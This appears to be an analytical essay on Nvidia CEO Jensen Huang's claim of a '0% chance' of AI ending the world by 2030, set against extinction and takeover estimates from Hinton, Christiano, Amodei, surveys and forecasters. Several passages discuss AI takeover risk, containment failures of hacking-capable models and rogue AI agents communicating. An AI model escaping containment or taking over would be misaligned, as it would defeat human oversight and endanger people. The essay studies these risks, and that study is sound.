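Huang is partly right about antitrust, since a joint slowdown may well require an exemption or at least an assurance from the government. He is also right to be wary of such an exemption, because it could protect ordinary collusion. But Hong reports that Amodei's proposals in September also included independent evaluators, common safety standards and international cooperation. Evaluators and standards would give the labs more obligations, and neither requires relief from product liability. Huang has better grounds for doubting Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called for caution that month but had earlier argued that regulation would hinder AI companies.

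"Not asking for more laws" is wrong as a description of Anthropic. Amodei had campaigned for a national transparency standard and against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and Nvidia complained in 2025 that he wanted too much regulation. The two complaints would be consistent if the labs wanted new rules for their rivals and exemptions for themselves, but Huang would then have to show that the labs' proposed rules exempt them, and the transparency standard would cover Anthropic.

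### Does alarm do harm?

On No Priors in January 2026, Huang complained that the doomers had "done a lot of damage". He argued in part that frightening people discourages investment that would make AI safer. He later put more emphasis on careers, telling Klein that fear of having no job prospects could keep young people out of college, and that nobody should assume an alarmist is "doing a social good", as Scribner reported. He also told Klein that alarm was reducing public support for the industry, including in local communities, according to Dina.

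Huang's favourite example is radiology. About ten years ago, some of the people now warning of catastrophe advised students not to become radiologists because computers would soon read the scans. He told Patel that there is now a shortage of radiologists and that the forecasters had confused a task, reading scans, with a job, caring for patients. He fears people will make the same mistake about software engineers.

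Huang's radiology example is good evidence against confident forecasts about jobs. It is weaker evidence that the forecasts did harm, because a shortage of radiologists doesn't prove that they caused it, and Huang doesn't say how many students they put off. The example has nothing to do with extinction, since someone can tell students to train as radiologists and still worry about losing control of AI.

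The claim about investment is harder to believe. In April, after several years of loud warnings about AI, Huang told Patel that demand for chips exceeded supply. Investment in safety could still have suffered while overall AI spending boomed, but warnings seem at least as likely to increase it. Amodei says he warns about the risks so that the industry will invest in safety techniques and won't have to slow down later.

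Even if alarm about AI does harm, that harm has to be weighed against the danger of AI itself. A shortage of engineers would be worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe that was at all likely, but it would achieve nothing if the catastrophe was impossible. Huang can treat the harm as decisive because he has already concluded that the danger isn't real, which is the question in dispute. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang would be more credible if he spent more time acknowledging people's fears and explaining why they should be less afraid.

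### Who has more to gain

Critics can easily question Huang's motives too. Nvidia sells more chips as AI grows and governments restrict it less. It also invests in its own customers, who spend much of their money on its chips. Huang joked at the Goldman Sachs conference that "we put in one, and a hundred comes back in". In 2025, Amodei complained of personal attacks from people "far more financially invested" in AI than he was. Anthropic was then worth about $61 billion, while Amodei put the companies of some of his critics at $4 trillion.

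Huang's interest is larger than Amodei's and more clearly one-sided. Almost any limit on AI would reduce Nvidia's sales, whereas Amodei's warnings could hurt or help Anthropic. The warnings have brought him into conflict with the White House and one of his own investors, and a slowdown would reduce Anthropic's income. But warnings that a product is dangerously powerful also advertise its power, strict rules are easier for a rich lab to meet than for a startup, and export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

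None of this means that either man is lying. Gordon thinks Huang is "talking his own book", a trader's phrase for promoting what one already owns, but is also genuinely optimistic about technology. The Search Engine podcast episode *One man could slow down AI. He won't. Why?* (2026) asks whether Huang's confidence comes from conviction, insulation, salesmanship or something else. More than one of these could easily apply, since someone who has spent thirty years building a company around a technology has probably come to believe in it.

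A speaker's motives matter when people have to take their word for something, because a claim they would make whether or not it was true tells listeners little. Few outsiders can check Huang's assurance that China already has enough chips. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, calls him an unreliable narrator and advises readers to treat his statements with "bounded distrust". Motives matter equally when Amodei says that Anthropic's models become easier to control with each release. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight, but it can be hard to identify one. Nvidia would sell much of the computing power needed for the far more extensive testing that Huang advises labs to do, even though his advice sounds like a restraint on the industry.

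An argument is different from a person's word because other people can check its steps. Amodei claims that a lab which stops alone won't stop its rivals, and Huang claims that existing liability law already covers many harms. Neither claim is weaker because Amodei runs a lab or Huang sells chips. Discounting a person's word also doesn't show that the opposite is true. The danger could be real even if Amodei exaggerated it to sell software, and Huang could be right even if he denied it to sell chips.

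Amodei complained of ad hominem attacks, but in the same interview he said opponents of regulation had "dollar signs in all of their eyes". Both men now support outside examination of the labs, which would give the public a better basis for judgment than either man's sincerity.

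## What his "0% chance" means as an estimate of extinction risk

Huang's 0% figure, the only number he is known to have put on the danger, refers to 2030. "2030 is not going to be the end of the world," he told CBS News, which began releasing the interview on September 18, 2026. "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world." Hong reports that Huang also called concerns about AI safety legitimate and wanted the industry to go as fast as it can, "but not faster than we should".

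Huang was probably answering former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that, but gave no figure for 2040 or 2060.

In July, Huang told Axios it was "complete nonsense" that AI "is going to be the end of humanity", but he gave no probability or time frame. Taken literally, he denied only that extinction is certain, and most of the people who warn about it would agree. Geoffrey Hinton, the best known of them, thinks humanity is more likely to survive than not. Huang surely meant something stronger, but we can only guess how much stronger.

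Huang also said that AI companies should slow down, or stop for a time, if they felt "out of control". *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he gave this advice on September 14, at the All-In Summit. CBS released its first excerpt four days later. Dina dated the advice to August and saw the 0% as a hardening of his view over several weeks, but four days is too short a gap to show much of a change of mind. The two remarks are also compatible, since an out-of-control lab could do a lot of damage without causing human extinction.

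### How his figure compares with others

Huang mainly disputes Hinton's estimate, which news reports give in several versions. In December 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same range for "the coming decades". Scribner describes the estimate as the chance of societal collapse, which people could survive.

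On the BBC's *Newsnight* on September 9, 2026, Hinton said that 10 per cent did not seem an unreasonable estimate and that 1 per cent would be silly, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). His estimate roughly matched that of Coxon, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Hinton said he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later thought it was 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or less.

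The versions are consistent if his general range is 10 to 20 per cent and he will defend the low end, 10 per cent, even for the next decade or so. But a 10 per cent risk over ten years is about three times as high per year as the same risk over thirty, so he has become much more worried even though his headline figure has hardly changed.

Other well-known estimates differ in what they count as doom. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that February that the chance of "annihilation" was 20 per cent. *My views on "doom"*, an April 2023 post by Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. In November 2026 Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that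 he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Published lists put Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, below 0.01 per cent, and he has said the danger is smaller than that from an asteroid.

Surveys give lower figures than Hinton's. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power within a century. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, meaning someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. Both surveys are old for this field. The tournament's forecasters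 expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 or later, but it did so in 2025.

| Who | When | Event | Time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | September 2026 | End of the world | 2030 | 0% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" |
| Christiano | April 2023 | AI takeover | None | 22% |
| Coxon | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Over 10% |
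| Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Roughly ten years | About 10% |
| Hinton | December 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Musk | February 2025 | "Annihilation" | None | 20% |
| LeCun | By 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | None | Under 0.01% |
| AI researchers (median) | Late 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
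| AI experts (median) | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

Christiano's Toronto warning comes closest to contradicting Huang, because the three years it covers end before 2030. But it warns of a takeover, which might not kill anybody, and the 22 per cent Christiano gave in 2023 had no time limit. LeCun's figure is slightly higher than Huang's, but his claim is much broader because it has no end date.

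Lists of p(doom) figures usually give one number for each person. Listing Jensen Huang at 0% would present his claim about the next four years as a claim about all time.

### What a 10 per cent risk implies for 2030

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction over the next 30 years, and the risk is the same every year. The chance of surviving all 30 years is then 0.9, so the chance of surviving any single year is the thirtieth root of 0.9, or about 0.9965. The yearly risk is therefore about 0.35 per cent, and the risk over four years is 1 − 0.9965⁴, or about 1.4 per cent.

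On that view, humanity has a 98.6 per cent chance of surviving past 2030. If the risk grows as AI becomes more capable, as most worried people expect, even less of it falls in the first four years. Huang could therefore be almost right about 2030 while humanity still faced a serious risk later. He would be further off under Hinton's newer view, because 10 per cent over ten years implies about 4 per cent over four.

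The superforecasters are much closer to Huang. Their 0.38 per cent estimate, spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, comes to about 0.02 per cent for any four-year period.

Waiting until 2030 won't settle much either, because if the world survives, nearly every forecast in the table will look almost as accurate as Huang's. Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the world survives, Huang's 0 per cent scores 0, and a forecast of 1.4 per cent scores 0.014², or about 0.0002. Even the 4 per cent forecast scores less than 0.002, while a 50 per cent forecast would score 0.25.

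### Zero and almost zero

A probability of exactly zero is a much stronger claim than a very small one. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, a person multiplies their earlier odds on a hypothesis by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Because zero multiplied by any number is zero, someone who truly gave extinction a 0 per cent chance would have to keep that figure even if extinction were already under way.

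Unlike an estimate of zero, a tiny estimate can rise with new evidence. Suppose a person starts at 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000, and then sees evidence that is 10,000 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Their estimate rises to about 9 per cent. For this reason, statisticians advise against giving a probability of exactly zero to anything that isn't logically impossible.

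Huang almost certainly doesn't believe the chance is literally zero. He told Ezra Klein that labs unable to contain their models should close, so some evidence would alarm him. In conversation, "0% chance" usually means "stop worrying about it", and it would be unfair to treat a remark in a television interview as a calculated estimate.

But if he means a small number, its size matters. Most people would round 0.01 per cent to zero, but in a world of about eight billion people, a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction is equivalent, on average, to 800,000 deaths, and a 1.4 per cent chance to more than 100 million. Even a government that accepted the 0.01 per cent figure would have reason to spend heavily on prevention. Rounding it to zero removes that reason without any argument about the size of the risk.

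### "Not grounded on science"

When Klein raised Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent, Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science" or on research. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he added, according to Scribner.

Huang is right that nobody has measured the risk of extinction from AI. There are no earlier cases to count, and researchers have no agreed model for calculating a figure. Hinton told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", and he said on *Newsnight* that nobody knows how to make a sensible one. His own number has also been attached to different events and time limits, which is another reason not to treat it as a measurement.

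But if there isn't enough evidence to calculate the probability of extinction, Huang can't have calculated that it is zero. Ignorance about a risk is a reason to consider a wide range of estimates, and it would be strange if it ruled out every estimate except one that expresses complete certainty.

Huang could reply that the burden of proof lies with the people predicting something unprecedented. People have forecast doom from many earlier technologies, and humanity has survived. This is a reasonable argument for starting with a low estimate, and it is stronger for 2030 than for 2060, because killing every person on Earth within four years would be extremely hard for any human or AI. Hinton mentions cyberattacks and a deadly virus designed by AI, either of which could be catastrophic but still leave survivors. However, earlier technologies didn't pursue goals on their own, so their record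 is only a rough guide to AI and supports a small probability for 2030, but not zero.

Hinton defends his own figure as a warning. Constantin reports that Hinton, replying to Huang in October, said he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that someone told a bus had a 10 per cent chance of crashing wouldn't get on. The comparison explains why a risk can matter even when the bad outcome is unlikely, but it depends on the 10 per cent figure, which Huang disputes. People also lose very little by staying off a bus, while giving up advanced AI could mean giving up new medicines.

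Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, joined about 400 scientists that month in calling for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models able to hack, and record each time containment fails. Such a record would provide better evidence by showing whether failures were becoming rarer or more serious as models improved, though it couldn't be used to calculate a probability of extinction. Huang told Klein he wants the debate to be "evidence based", which gives him good reason to support the proposal.

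### Hinton and the radiologists

Huang also told Klein that the doomers' "track record is horrible", and Constantin quotes him as saying of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." His best example is from 2016, when Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

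The ten years have now passed, and the advice was bad. Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American radiology programmes had offered a record 1,208 training positions that year and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Steve Lohr of *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

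That defence is partly fair, since he did talk about reading scans. But he also gave career advice, and anyone who followed it missed out on a well-paid job that hospitals were struggling to fill. He was also very confident. It is reasonable to trust his forecasts that give a date somewhat less, especially when they depend on how quickly a new ability changes the world outside the laboratory.

Some of Hinton's predictions have been right. He spent decades arguing that neural networks would work when most of his colleagues thought they were a dead end. His student Alex Krizhevsky made the 2012 breakthrough on Nvidia's cards, and Huang's company owes much of its value to Hinton having been right about neural networks. Hinton also points out that rogue AI agents communicating with one another sounded like science fiction only a few years ago. Constantin quotes him as saying, "And it's all happened,"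 and the attack on Hugging Face lends that claim some support.

None of these predictions reveals much about extinction. A 10 per cent estimate isn't proved wrong when the event fails to happen, just as a dry day doesn't disprove a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of rain. Coxon and Hinton's ten-year period has barely begun. And if a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so every such prediction that people can look back on must have failed, and the record will always look horrible.

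### How the press and the White House use his view

News reports often leave out the 2030 date. The summary line of Hong's article in *Fortune* gives Huang's view as a 0 per cent chance of "AI doomsday", although the article quotes him in full. Dina's headline is "Now he says 0%". Other reports include the date, including IANS's *AI poses ‘zero' pc risk of world’s end by 2030* (2026) and Revell's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (2026). A reader who sees only a version without the date will think Huang ruled out extinction altogether.

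Reporters also use him as a ready-made opponent for the labs. Axios called him AI's "anti-doom evangelist" in July. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) places his remarks next to the warnings that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were giving the United Nations. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) presents him as giving one of the sharpest rebuttals to the labs' request for a coordinated slowdown, but the remark it cites, his suggestion that alarm about cybersecurity doubles as a sales pitch, doesn't answer the case for slowing down.

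President Trump went further than Huang has. When Trump phoned Huang on stage at the All-In Summit, he said that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Huang said Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Dina notes that Huang did not use the word "hoax" himself. At the same event, he praised Coxon's courage and said companies should take whistleblowers seriously, which would be odd advice if he thought they were taking part in a hoax. However, his claim to CBS that the labs' leaders had "ulterior reasons" was much closer to Trump's view.

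Trump and Huang clearly agree, but it is harder to show that Huang changed Trump's mind. *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had already dismissed fears of extinction before the call. The administration's AI Action Plan called for faster innovation and fewer regulatory constraints in July 2025, a year before Huang told Axios that the end of humanity was nonsense. Trump also has his own reasons for wanting AI to grow quickly, chiefly the economy and competition with China. In September he said that existing criminal and civil law could deal with AI, as Huang also argues. He may have got this argument from Huang, but it is common among opponents of new regulation.

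Huang has the access to be influential. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* says that his relationship with the administration has "coincided with" major policy wins for Nvidia, including permission to resume some chip exports to China, but it doesn't say that he caused them. Still, he asked for a specific decision on chips and got it. The reports of his alliance with Trump against the doomers identify no comparable decision on AI safety that went his way because he asked.
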